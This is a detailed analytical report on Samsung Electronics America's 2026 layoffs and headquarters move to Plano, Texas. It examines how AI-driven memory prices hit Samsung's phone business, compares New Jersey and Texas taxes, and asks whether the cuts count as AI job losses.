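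Some of the changes made the cuts sound milder. The Jerusalem Post's phrase "relocate or resign" leaves out the people who never had the choice, though the article does mention that Samsung had already laid some off. Gilbert (2026) put it briefly and accurately in International Employment Lawyer, writing that more than 700 staff would "either move states or be laid off".

Allwork.Space's *Samsung Lays Off U.S. Workers During Headquarters Move* (2026) reprinted Reuters' text but added a motive in its headline, which continued "While Redirecting Resources Toward AI Chips". Reuters had used "redirecting" about Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which it mentioned as a comparison. In the Reuters story, only the current employee connected job losses at SEA with a shift of resources to chips, and that employee was worried about what might come next.

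## What Samsung's accounts show

Samsung Electronics made record profits, nearly all from chips, while SEA was cutting jobs. The consumer division, whose products SEA sells, lost money in the second and third quarters of 2026. AI was the main cause of both the profits and the losses, because data centres pushed up the price of memory, which phones also need. The losses gave Samsung a reason to cut costs at SEA, but the savings are far too small to suggest that it cut the jobs to pay for chip plants.

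### Profit by division

For April to June 2026, Samsung (2026) reported an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of 89.5 trillion won, or about $67 billion, of which the chip division earned 89.2 trillion. From July to September, the chip division earned 106.5 trillion of the group's 107.4 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The consumer division lost 0.8 trillion won that quarter, its second quarterly loss in a row, according to 박's *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실* (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24.

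The 2025 columns in the table come from Samsung (2025) for the second quarter and Samsung (2025) for the third.

| Operating profit, trillion won | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole group | 4.7 | 89.5 | 12.2 | 107.4 |
| Chip division | 0.4 | 89.2 | 7.0 | 106.5 |
| Mobile and networks | 3.1 | −0.7 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Televisions and appliances | 0.2 | Slight loss | −0.1 | −0.2 |

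(The rows don't add up to the group total because they leave out Samsung's display-panel subsidiary and Harman, its car electronics and audio company.)

In the second quarter of 2025, mobile and networks earned about two thirds of the group's profit, and chips earned less than a tenth. Write-downs of unsold stock and US restrictions on exports to China had made chip profit unusually low that quarter. The third quarter is a fairer basis for comparison, and chip profit for that quarter still rose fifteenfold in a year.

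The mobile business did not lose money for lack of sales. Its revenue, including networks, rose from 29.2 to 33.2 trillion won in the second quarter and from 34.1 to 37.7 trillion in the third. Subtracting operating profit from revenue gives its costs:

- Second quarter: 26.1 trillion won in 2025, 33.9 trillion in 2026
- Third quarter: 30.5 trillion won in 2025, 38.3 trillion in 2026

Costs rose by 7.8 trillion won in each quarter, about twice as much as revenue did. Some of that increase came from selling more phones, or more expensive ones, but Samsung blamed the fall in earnings on component costs.

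In the first nine months of 2026, the whole consumer division's revenue also rose, by more than 9 trillion won from a year earlier, while its operating profit fell by about 10 trillion won, according to 전 (2026), in *매출 9조 늘고 영업익 10조 줄었다...노태문 DX의 9개월*. More than 8 trillion won of that fall came in the second and third quarters, so the division's finances were worsening quickly as SEA prepared its cuts.

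### How AI demand produces both results

DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers, links the two results. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a more expensive kind, made of stacked DRAM chips and placed beside AI processors. Phones also need NAND flash, which stores apps and photos, and its price rose for similar reasons.

The chain of events starts with orders from data centres. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that surveys memory prices, estimated that large cloud companies would increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and spend 47% of the total on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts that share at 68% in 2027.

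These companies were buying a lot of ordinary memory as well as HBM. Running a trained AI model for users takes ordinary servers as well as AI processors, particularly when the model works as an agent that carries out tasks in other software. Counterpoint, another research firm, found that AI data centres had gone from one conventional processor for every four AI chips to one for every two, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). HBM revenue nearly doubled, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew even faster.

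Memory makers could not produce much more because new plants take years to build. Counterpoint did not expect the main new plants to start production until 2028. Instead, memory makers moved existing capacity to the products that earned them the most. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) describes a shift in production to HBM and server memory, with fewer shipments to makers of personal computers. Phone makers were also competing for the remaining supply.

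Contract prices then rose. Makers negotiate these prices with large customers, usually every quarter. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports that ordinary DRAM almost doubled in price in the first quarter, and gives a forecast for the second. The table also includes phone memory prices from TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) and *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*, and the third-quarter forecast from its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

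| Quarter of 2026 | Ordinary DRAM, change on previous quarter | Phone DRAM, change on previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | +93% to 98% (survey result) | No separate figure |
| Second | +58% to 63% (forecast) | +78% to 83% for the newer type (estimate) |
| Third | +13% to 18% (forecast) | +8% to 13% (forecast) |

Because the increases compound, memory that cost $10 at the end of 2025 would have cost about $31 by the second quarter if the forecast was right. The forecast may have been too low. *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, gives increases of about 80% for the second quarter and 40% for the third.

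Counterpoint's revenue figures support the same conclusion. In the third quarter of 2026, the industry's DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but makers shipped only about 4% more memory. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

A chip maker keeps most of a price increase, since a higher price doesn't make the chip more expensive to produce. Samsung sold $72.8 billion of DRAM in the third quarter, more than any other company, according to TrendForce figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Baburajan (2026) calculated in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* that Samsung's chip division kept about 72% of its revenue as operating profit.

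Some of that money came from inside Samsung, because its phones use memory from its own chip division as well as from other suppliers. Part of the mobile business's extra cost is therefore extra revenue for the chip division. In the second quarter, the combined revenue of the chip, mobile, television and display businesses was 182.7 trillion won, but the group reported only 171.5 trillion. The difference of at least 11 trillion won is mostly sales between parts of Samsung, including display panels as well as chips.

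The mobile loss is still real, because when Samsung puts a memory chip in a Galaxy phone, it gives up the high price that a data centre would have paid for equivalent memory. But the group as a whole lost much less from expensive memory than the mobile figures suggest, and gained far more. Samsung's chip division was raising prices faster than its rival SK hynix. TrendForce described its approach to phone memory in the second quarter as "more aggressive", with one steep increase, while SK hynix preferred gradual ones.

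### What this does to the price of a phone

Take a hypothetical phone that Samsung sells to a retailer for $400. It costs $360 to make and sell, including $60 for memory, so Samsung earns $40. If the price of memory rises by 60%:

$60 × 0.60 = $36 in extra cost

$40 − $36 = $4 left

If memory prices rise by 80%, close to TrendForce's estimate of the second-quarter rise for the newer type of phone memory, each phone costs $48 more to make and Samsung loses $8 on it.

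The example probably understates how much the cost of a phone's memory rose in 2026. TrendForce expected the average phone that year to have 8.5 gigabytes (68 gigabits) of DRAM. At Counterpoint's third-quarter average price of $1.90 per gigabit, that much would cost about $129, up from about $29 a year earlier. The real increase was probably smaller, because the average price includes HBM and server memory, which tend to cost more than phone memory.

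Samsung could add the $36 to the price, but a 9% increase would deter some buyers. It could also put less memory in its phones. TrendForce found phone makers doing this in May, cutting many expensive models from 16 gigabytes to 12 and returning mid-range phones to 8. Or Samsung could shift its sales towards expensive phones, where memory makes up a smaller part of the price. This helped in the third quarter, when new folding phones raised Samsung's average selling price and reduced the loss in its mobile and networks business from 0.7 to 0.6 trillion won. Before the results, some observers had feared a mobile loss of more than 1 trillion won.

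### Apple, Chinese televisions and tariffs

Besides its problem with memory, the consumer division faced competition in phones and televisions. Its main rival in expensive phones is Apple, which outsells it in the United States. The Chinese companies TCL and Hisense sell large televisions at lower prices. Samsung blamed "intensified competition" for weaker television earnings in the second and third quarters of 2025, without naming any competitors.

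Neither kind of competition can explain a swing this large. Televisions and appliances went from a profit of 0.2 trillion won in the second quarter of 2025 to a loss of the same amount in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, mobile and networks went from a profit of 3.1 trillion won to a loss of 0.6 trillion, a change about nine times as large. Samsung was still the largest phone maker in the third quarter of 2026, with 23% of worldwide sales, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that Baburajan cited. Apple may still have limited how far Samsung could raise its prices, which matters more when costs are rising.

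The effect of tariffs is harder to assess. They could affect SEA in particular, because it sells mostly imported products. In a July 2025 release, Samsung said it expected uncertainty over tariffs to continue and that the consumer division would try to limit the effects, but it gave no figures. Its release for the second quarter of 2026 did not mention tariffs.

The one piece of bad news about North America in the third-quarter results is that the networks business, which has a centre in Plano, earned less, partly because of lower sales in the region. But this decline came after SEA had sent out its notices, and networks earnings had improved in the second quarter.

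### What Samsung was spending on chips

Samsung was expanding chip production throughout this period. In October 2025 it planned to add capacity for its newest generation of DRAM during 2026, and in July it confirmed a second plant in Taylor, Texas. The first Taylor plant belongs to its foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, not to the memory business that earned the record profits.

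The group's capital expenditure was 14.1 trillion won (about $10.5 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). This was 31.5% less than analysts had expected. S&P Global put Samsung's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, at 91.0 trillion won for the quarter. That figure is surprisingly high because it exceeds the quarter's operating profit, but even half of it would have paid for the quarter's investment three times.

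Samsung had enough money for chip plants but lacked finished factory space, which it couldn't get quickly however much it spent. In its second-quarter release, Samsung said it expected supply constraints to continue "despite efforts to increase production".

### What the job cuts could save

Samsung has not said how much it expects to save at SEA. A rough estimate requires assumptions about how many positions SEA eliminated and how much each one cost. The table is based on a cost of $150,000 a year per position, including salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes, which seems reasonable for an office with many senior sales and marketing staff. It uses an exchange rate of 1,340 won to the dollar, roughly the rate in late October 2026.

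The first two rows assume that SEA kept every position for which it offered relocation. The first row assumes it made offers to nearly everyone on its New Jersey list, and the second assumes it made them to just over half. The last row counts every affected role as eliminated.

| Positions eliminated | Saving per year | Saving per quarter, trillion won | Share of mobile and networks' Q2 loss | Share of Q2 chip profit |
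| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | $21 million | 0.007 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 470 | $71 million | 0.024 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 839 | $126 million | 0.042 | 6% | 0.05% |

These are savings in a normal year. Samsung would save less in the first year because it has to pay for severance and relocation. If 370 people each received a $50,000 relocation package, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $18.5 million, about a quarter of the annual saving in the middle row. The estimate also leaves out rent and taxes, which could matter as much as payroll.

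A higher cost per employee wouldn't change the conclusion. At $250,000 each, eliminating all 839 positions would still cover only about 10% of the second-quarter loss. If SEA had closed both its large offices and dismissed all of the roughly 2,300 people there, the savings at $150,000 each would have covered about a sixth of the loss, but SEA would have had hardly anyone left to sell Samsung's products.

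Even the largest annual saving in the table, $126 million, is small compared with the chip business. At its third-quarter rate of profit, the chip division earned that much in about three and a half hours. At the second-quarter rate of investment, it would have covered a little more than one day of the group's capital spending. Samsung may have wanted to shrink its consumer business while it expanded in chips, but it did not need savings from SEA's payroll to fund the expansion.

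### Whether the losses explain the cuts

A saving too small to pay for a chip plant can still matter to the managers of a division that is losing money. If Samsung judges each division on its own results, as large companies usually do, the consumer division's managers get no credit for record memory profits. They can't control the price of DRAM, but they can decide how many people work in sales and marketing. They might look for a saving equal to 3% of one quarter's loss, alongside higher prices, cheaper components and lower advertising costs.

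The timing fits this explanation. When Samsung opened its Englewood Cliffs headquarters in September 2025, its mobile and networks business was about to report a quarterly profit of 3.6 trillion won. When it told staff about the move to Texas the following May, the business was in the middle of its first loss-making quarter of 2026. Samsung didn't publish that loss until 30 July, a month after SEA's notices, but its managers would have expected it. By the end of March, memory prices had almost doubled in three months, and TrendForce was forecasting another large rise. Still, companies plan headquarters moves months in advance, so Samsung may have started planning this one before the outlook became this bad.

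In its second-quarter release, Samsung said the mobile business would "pursue efficiency initiatives to mitigate the impact of rising costs". This could refer to job cuts like SEA's, but it could as easily refer to factories, advertising or parts. Samsung also uses this kind of language in good years and bad. In July 2025, when mobile and networks was earning 3.1 trillion won a quarter, it credited "efficient resource management" for the mobile business's good margins, and that October it promised "cost efficiency via process optimization" for 2026.

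A bigger gap in the evidence is that the quarterly results don't report SEA separately, but combine its sales with those of Samsung's consumer businesses in the rest of the world. A sales subsidiary typically buys products from its parent at a price the parent sets, so SEA could have made a profit in the quarter when the global mobile business made a loss. The results therefore can't show whether SEA was overstaffed, or whether Samsung cut more deeply in the United States than elsewhere.

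By October, Samsung's managers were linking AI, component prices and cost-cutting more openly. In a message to staff for the company's anniversary, Roh Tae-moon, the head of the consumer division, called for lower costs because demand for AI chips had raised component prices, according to 황 (2026), in *삼성전자 57주년⋯DS '호황 경계'·DX 'AI 혁신' 강조 [종합]*. His reported remarks did not mention SEA and came four months after its notices went out, so they are better evidence of the pressure on the division than of why SEA cut particular jobs.

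Samsung's chief financial officer, Park Soon-cheol, told investors in October that rising costs would continue to reduce the consumer division's profits. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecasts that server memory prices will keep rising every quarter through the second half of 2027, though more slowly. It attributes the increases partly to cloud companies, which are already stockpiling for a shortage they expect that year.

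## Why Texas: taxes, costs and nearness to other operations

SEA most likely chose Plano because it wanted one main office instead of two and already had the larger one there. The move probably saves it little or no New Jersey corporate tax, because that tax depends on where SEA sells its products. Critics in New Jersey nevertheless blamed the state's 11.5% rate, the highest in the country. Texas has cheaper housing and no personal income tax, which are better cost arguments, although most of the benefit goes to employees. Samsung has not published a comparison of the two sites, so any ranking of its reasons is an inference.

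### Who gives which reason

In June Samsung said the move would strengthen "alignment across teams and offices". In July it said it also wanted to bring more teams together in a "growing technology and AI ecosystem", according to a Reuters report reprinted by Allwork.Space. Samsung did not mention taxes in either statement.

On the day the news broke, New Jersey's Assembly Republicans posted a photograph of the previous autumn's ribbon-cutting and wrote that Samsung had needed only eight months to decide the state's "tax-and-regulation environment wasn't worth it". They aimed the post at Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic governor, who had been in office for just over four months. John Azzariti, a Republican assemblyman, told Fazelpoor that Texas "didn't win Samsung by accident".

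The New Jersey Business and Industry Association (NJBIA) blamed "decades of anti-business policies". Its president, Michele Siekerka, was less critical of the governor than Republicans were, saying that the state's poor reputation long predated Sherrill. NJBIA asked lawmakers to let part of the corporate tax expire, reconsider the state's land-use rules and drop two proposals, the Climate Superfund Act and one on independent contractors. Apart from the tax change, these requests have little obvious connection to Samsung, which sells phones and rents its office.

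Joseph Foudy, an economist at New York University, thought efficiency was the main reason for the move. He told NorthJersey.com, in an article republished by the Rutgers Bloustein School, that Samsung wanted its headquarters within a few hours' drive of its Texas operations. John Boyd, a consultant who advises companies on where to locate, cited taxes but also where employees want to live and can afford to raise a family. Boyd has a financial interest in relocations, and his clients include companies expanding in Texas. His firm began in Princeton, New Jersey, and is now based in Florida, according to *Expert weighs Sherrill agenda, NJ competitiveness* (Fazelpoor, 2026).

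James Hughes, a professor of urban planning at Rutgers University, saw reasons for Samsung to stay in New Jersey. He cited the state's schools and Bergen County's large Korean-American population, which he expected Samsung's Korean executives to value. He called the departure "a tough deal for New Jersey" and said the schools had not been enough to keep the company.

Sherrill's office declined to comment to NorthJersey.com, News 12 and New Jersey 101.5, and did not answer CoStar. She appears to have made no public comment on Samsung since. At a business summit in March, before the announcement, she said too many companies had told her state they had to leave "to grow or to just get by". She blamed slow permits and licensing, and in April her administration opened a pilot programme that lets applicants track their permits online. The programme may help companies that want to build, but SEA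 had moved into an existing building.

### Who pays the 11.5%

New Jersey's ordinary corporate tax rate is 9% for larger businesses. From 2024 to 2028, companies with more than $10 million of taxable income in the state also pay a 2.5% charge that supports its public transport company, according to the New Jersey Division of Taxation's *Corporate Transit Fee* page. A company above that threshold pays 11.5% on all of its New Jersey taxable income, as the accounting firm Grant Thornton explains, so earning one dollar over the threshold can add $250,000 to its tax bill.

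About 600 companies owe the extra charge, according to *Very Big, Very Few, and Far Away* (Chen, 2024), a report for the left-leaning think tank New Jersey Policy Perspective. Using state data, Chen found that 81% of them were headquartered outside New Jersey. These out-of-state companies pay because they make profits from New Jersey customers.

New Jersey taxes a national company on a share of its total profit. Until 2012, half of this share depended on sales, a quarter on property and a quarter on payroll. A company with its headquarters in the state had more property and payroll there, so it paid more tax. Since 2014, the share has depended on sales alone (Justia, *Section 54:10A-6*, 2023). Sales of goods count as New Jersey sales if the company ships the goods to New Jersey.

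NJBIA wrote in its guide to the reform that the old system "still punished companies that called New Jersey home". It gave the example of a company with $35 million in national profit that had 6.25% of its sales, a quarter of its property and a third of its payroll in New Jersey. At the 9% rate, the reform cut the company's New Jersey tax from about $558,000 to about $197,000.

### What the move does to SEA's tax bill

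Texas has no ordinary corporate income tax, but companies doing business there may owe a franchise tax. The Texas Comptroller's *Franchise Tax* page gives a rate of 0.75% for 2026 and 2027, or 0.375% for retailers and wholesalers. SEA probably pays the higher rate, because companies that mostly sell goods made by an affiliate don't qualify for the lower one under Texas law.

Texas franchise tax applies to a company's "margin", which is larger than its profit. Avalara's *What is Texas franchise tax?* (2023) lists four ways to calculate it: 70% of revenue, revenue minus the cost of goods, revenue minus staff pay, or revenue minus $1 million. Texas generally taxes a share of the margin equal to the share of the company's receipts that comes from Texas.

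SEA's profits are not public, so this example uses a made-up company of the same type. It has $20 billion of US revenue, pays $16 billion for the goods it sells and makes a profit of $1 billion. It makes 3% of its sales in New Jersey and 9% in Texas, close to each state's share of the US population. Moving its headquarters from New Jersey to Texas cuts New Jersey's share of its payroll and property from 40% to zero.

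New Jersey: $1 billion × 3% × 11.5% = $3.45 million

Texas: ($20 billion − $16 billion) × 9% × 0.75% = $2.7 million

Neither calculation uses the location of the headquarters. The table also shows what New Jersey would charge under its old formula at today's rate.

| Annual tax | Headquarters in New Jersey | Headquarters in Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey, current formula | $3.45 million | $3.45 million |
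| Texas franchise tax | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| New Jersey, old formula | $24.7 million | $1.7 million |

The move saves this company no New Jersey tax under the present formula. It would have saved $23 million a year under the old one, and the critics would then have had a strong case.

Comparing the 0.75% and 11.5% tax rates directly exaggerates the gap between the states. In the example, the company pays Texas $2.7 million, or 3% of its profit of about $90 million from Texas customers. If it made a loss, it would still owe Texas the franchise tax because its margin would remain positive.

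A federal law from 1959 bars a state from taxing the income of an outside company whose only business there is seeking orders for goods that it ships from elsewhere. If SEA kept only travelling salespeople in New Jersey, it might avoid the state's tax on its income altogether. That seems unlikely, because SEA also provides repairs and services and, according to Korean reports, planned to leave some staff behind.

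Sherrill's first budget also raised taxes on some companies. For about four years, a company can deduct no more than $1 million a year in past losses from its New Jersey income, according to the law firm Reed Smith. New Jersey Policy Perspective reports that the limit is projected to raise $485 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Sherrill signed it a month after Samsung told its staff about the move, though her tax proposals were already public. The limit could hurt SEA if it had large past losses, but moving to Plano would not avoid it either, because it applies to income from New Jersey sales.

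### Costs that do depend on the address

Employees who move to Texas stop paying New Jersey's personal income tax, which has rates from 1.4% to 10.75%. Texas has no such tax. An unmarried marketing manager earning $104,000 a year would save about $4,500. An executive earning $1.5 million would save about $128,000, since the top rate applies above $1 million.

Boyd called personal taxes and the cost of living "even more burdensome" than the corporate tax. He argued that they make it harder for a New Jersey company to recruit from other states and lead employees to ask for higher pay. Taxes are more likely to affect SEA this way than through the corporate rate, but SEA benefits only if it can pay people less in Texas or fill jobs there more easily. SEA may have kept existing employees' salaries the same, in which case those employees would get the savings.

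Housing probably matters more than income tax to most of them. NorthJersey.com quoted Zillow figures that put the average house price at $571,373 in New Jersey and $302,187 in Texas. These are statewide averages. Houses in Plano, an affluent suburb, cost well above the Texas average, and Bergen County is also expensive for New Jersey. Plano is still cheaper, but someone who sells a house near Englewood Cliffs probably couldn't buy a similar one there for half the price.

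The number of offices SEA keeps probably affects its costs more than the rent in each state. No published source gives SEA's rent at either site. At an assumed $30 per square foot a year, giving up the roughly 270,000 square feet that CoStar shows in Englewood Cliffs would save $8.1 million annually. The saving would start only when SEA's lease ended or another tenant took over the space. SEA moved there in 2025, so it may owe rent for years.

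SEA would also have saved rent by closing Plano and keeping New Jersey, but the New Jersey building was too small for its staff. About 2,200 people would have had 120 to 150 square feet each in Englewood Cliffs, depending on which measurement of the building is right, compared with about 180 in Plano. If SEA wanted everyone in one of its existing offices, Plano was the practical choice regardless of tax rates.

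### Near to what?

Foudy's argument about nearness is strong for phones but weak for chips. Samsung is building chip plants in Taylor, roughly three hours by road from Plano, but SEA doesn't make or sell those chips. *Samsung Electronics exec* (Cho, 2026), an article by the head of Samsung's American chip business, puts the company's total investment in Texas at around $40 billion by the end of 2026, yet that business has had its headquarters in Silicon Valley since 1983. If it can be run from California, the people who sell televisions seem unlikely to need to be near a chip plant.

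In the phone business, however, the move puts senior managers in the same buildings as many of the people they manage, because Plano already had SEA's mobile staff, phone engineers, customer care and network equipment centre. SEA gave a similar reason when it announced the campus in 2018. Its property director said bringing teams together would "foster collaboration, connectivity and well-being", according to Area Development.

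It is less clear what Samsung meant by an "AI ecosystem". It named no AI companies, laboratories or teams in Plano, and the phrase was not in its June statement. The telecommunications cluster around Plano is easier to identify. Dallas Innovates reported that the phone company AT&T is building a headquarters there, part of which it expects to occupy from the second half of 2028, and that Ericsson, which competes with Samsung in network equipment, has its US headquarters in the city. AT&T sells Samsung's phones, and Ericsson employs people whom Samsung might want to hire. But the move takes SEA's managers farther from Verizon, another large phone company, which is based in New York.

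### Why Samsung left so soon after arriving

When Samsung announced its move to a new headquarters in Englewood Cliffs, New Jersey, in August 2024, it faced nearly the same tax that the tax's critics say drove it out. Governor Phil Murphy, Sherrill's predecessor, had signed the 2.5% transit charge on 28 June, according to Deloitte's *State Tax Matters* (2024), so Samsung presumably knew about it. The 11.5% rate was not new either, because the state had charged an extra 2.5% on taxable income above $1 million from 2018 to 2023, according to the New Jersey Division of Taxation's *Surtax* page.

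The other explanations have the same problem. In 2024, Texas already had no personal income tax and cheaper houses, and SEA had been in its Plano campus for five years. An explanation based on any of these advantages also has to account for why it didn't persuade Samsung to move then.

Samsung most likely moved when it did because it had become less willing to pay for two large offices. The consumer division's profits fell sharply in 2026, and SEA was starting what it called a "business transformation". By then, managers may have seen a cost they accepted in 2024 as avoidable. SEA could act quickly because it already had a campus in Plano and didn't need to find or build a new office. It had received no state incentives for Englewood Cliffs, so it also had no New Jersey grant to repay.

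It is also possible that managers in New Jersey chose Englewood Cliffs and executives in Seoul later ordered the consolidation. Samsung has not said who made either decision.

### What studies of other companies find

State taxes can move jobs, as the critics say. Xavier Giroud and Joshua Rauh tested this in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (2019), using confidential census records of companies with sites in several states. They tracked each company's sites and employment as states changed their tax rates between 1977 and 2011.

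Giroud and Rauh checked whether tax itself was responsible by comparing two types of firm. Ordinary corporations pay corporate income tax, while many smaller firms pay none and pass their profits to owners, who pay personal income tax. If tax was responsible, each type should have reacted only to its own tax, and this is what they found. Among ordinary corporations, jobs and sites fell when the corporate tax rose, with a short-run elasticity (a measure of how strongly they responded) of −0.4 to −0.5. About half of the effect came from companies shifting activity to other states.

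Giroud and Rauh's data end in 2011, just before New Jersey began removing payroll and property from its tax formula, so a similar tax rise there today should give companies less reason to move staff. They also found that ordinary corporations did not respond to personal income tax rates, which counts against Boyd's view that those rates are the heavier burden. But they studied all kinds of workplaces, and a headquarters with many highly paid managers could be more sensitive to personal tax than a shop or warehouse.

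For *Why and Where Do Headquarters Move?* (2009), Vanessa Strauss-Kahn and Xavier Vives tracked about 30,000 US headquarters from 1996 to 2001 and found that about 5% moved each year. Headquarters tended to move to places with good airports, low corporate taxes, low wages, plenty of business services and other headquarters in the same industry. Dallas and the New York area both have good airports, but most of the other factors could favour Texas. The study therefore gives some support to nearly every side of the argument over Samsung's move, but it can't show which factor decided any single move.

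### ExxonMobil, Tesla and other departures

Samsung's move has little in common with ExxonMobil's, though critics often mentioned the two together. In May 2026 ExxonMobil's shareholders voted to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Its headquarters was already in Texas, as CoStar News pointed out, so the vote moved no office staff. News 12 incorrectly reported that the company had moved its headquarters. The closure of ExxonMobil's research centre in Clinton, New Jersey, is a closer comparison, because hundreds of jobs disappeared or left the state, according to New Jersey 101.5.

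Mercedes-Benz USA, Honeywell, Hertz and Sealed Air are better examples from Azzariti's list of earlier departures. All four moved their headquarters to southern states that have a corporate income tax, and none went to Texas. NJBIA also cites the fall in the number of New Jersey companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, from 22 in 2018 to 15 in 2025. Mergers and falling sales can also lower that number. SEA was never on the list, because it belongs to a foreign company.

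Reuters compared Samsung with Tesla and Oracle, which both moved their headquarters from California to Austin. Tesla is the more useful comparison because its move put managers beside a large new car factory, an important part of its business. SEA's move to its phone campus is similar but smaller.

### Whether Texas paid for the move

No public evidence shows that Plano or Texas offered SEA money to move, but neither has ruled it out, and the city declined to discuss incentives in June. A company that has already leased its offices and announced its decision is in a weak position to ask for a grant it had not negotiated beforehand.

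The US Commerce Department awarded Samsung Austin Semiconductor up to $4.745 billion for its Texas factories, according to NIST, the federal standards agency. That money supports chip manufacturing and doesn't pay for SEA's offices. If Plano agrees to a grant for the headquarters, the agreement should become public, because Texas cities have to report such agreements to the state comptroller.

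## Whether these count as AI job cuts

AI probably contributed to SEA's cuts by making memory expensive, which caused losses at the businesses whose products SEA sells. No published account shows software taking over the work of anyone SEA dismissed, and Samsung has not cited AI as a reason for the dismissals. Whether these were "AI job cuts" depends on which of at least four common meanings of the phrase is used.

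### Four meanings of an AI job cut

| Meaning | Evidence it would need | Evidence on SEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software now does the work | Named tasks, a tool in use, and the same output with fewer staff | None |
| The employer moved money from staff to AI | A budget or statement linking the two, and savings big enough to matter | No link, and very small savings |
| AI demand raised the employer's costs | Higher costs caused by AI, losses in the business, and a decision based on those losses | Strong on costs and losses, only circumstantial on the decision |
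| The employer blamed AI for cuts it made on other grounds | A statement blaming AI, and signs of a different reason | Samsung did not blame AI |

Some of SEA's work, such as customer care and routine marketing, is the kind that companies try to automate. Samsung also told Reuters that the changes could involve "certain functions that are optimized", according to ARY News. That could equally describe automation or merging two finance teams. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, and the labour data company Lightcast think an employer's plan should name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Samsung has not named any such work at SEA.

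Job adverts could help settle whether AI replaced these workers. If SEA advertises the same jobs in Plano, it still needs people to do them. If it doesn't, and sells as much as before, automation is a possible explanation, but so is a merger of duplicate teams.

The main evidence for the second meaning is timing. Samsung announced plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in chip plants in June 2026, the same month SEA sent out its notices. But even the highest estimate of SEA's annual payroll savings equals only a few hours of chip profit, so the cuts could hardly have affected those plans.

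The third meaning fits best, because the AI-driven memory shortage raised the cost of Samsung's phones, as TechSpot noted. This kind of AI job cut doesn't require the employer to use AI, and a maker of games consoles could face the same pressure. It is still unclear how many of SEA's cuts the shortage caused, because combining two offices would probably have duplicated some jobs even if memory had stayed cheap.

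Critics call the fourth practice "AI washing". Samsung mentioned AI only when it cited an "AI ecosystem" as an attraction of Plano, not as a reason for dismissing anyone. Others linked the cuts to AI, most directly Allwork.Space in its headline.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Reuters wrote that Samsung's cuts "mirror" those at Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which had cut jobs while shifting spending to AI infrastructure. Those three companies gave different explanations for their cuts, and sometimes a single company's explanation varied.

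Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. That October, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, mentioned how quickly AI was bringing change, but days later Jassy told investors that the reason was culture and that neither money nor AI was really driving the cuts for now. When Amazon cut about 16,000 more jobs in January 2026, Galetti wrote about removing layers of management and bureaucracy. Amazon did not say that either round was part of the AI-related reduction Jassy had predicted.

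Microsoft announced about 9,000 job cuts in July 2025. Later that month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that the company had laid people off even though it was investing more than ever in buildings and equipment and its total headcount was roughly unchanged. He did not say that the layoffs paid for the investment. In April 2026 Microsoft offered some long-serving American employees a voluntary retirement package.

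Meta came closest to the second meaning. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented a cut of about 5% as a way to remove low performers. A year later he told investors that one talented person could now complete projects that used to need a large team. In April 2026 Meta told staff it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, partly to offset its other investments. It was spending heavily on AI data centres by then, although "other investments" could also include other things.

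The comparison with Samsung is weak because these companies buy the chips Samsung sells. Together with Alphabet, Google's parent, they spent $230 billion on AI in 2024 and planned to spend over $320 billion in 2025, according to ABC 17 News. They have to finance that spending, and payroll savings could help a little. Samsung's chip division earns income from it. Samsung's phone business has to pay higher memory prices, but without the cloud revenue that Microsoft and Amazon hope to earn from their AI spending.

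### What employers tell the public

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the most widely quoted count of AI job cuts. It adds up the cuts that American employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28% (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

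The table compares the first 11 months of 2025 and 2026. The middle row is the total minus the AI figure.

| Announced cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer named AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

AI's share therefore rose from about 5% to 21% while the total fell sharply. Much of the fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92% after being unusually high in 2025. The total outside government still fell by roughly a quarter. AI may have destroyed many more jobs in 2026 while other causes destroyed far fewer, or employers may have given a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway. The count doesn't show which explanation is right.

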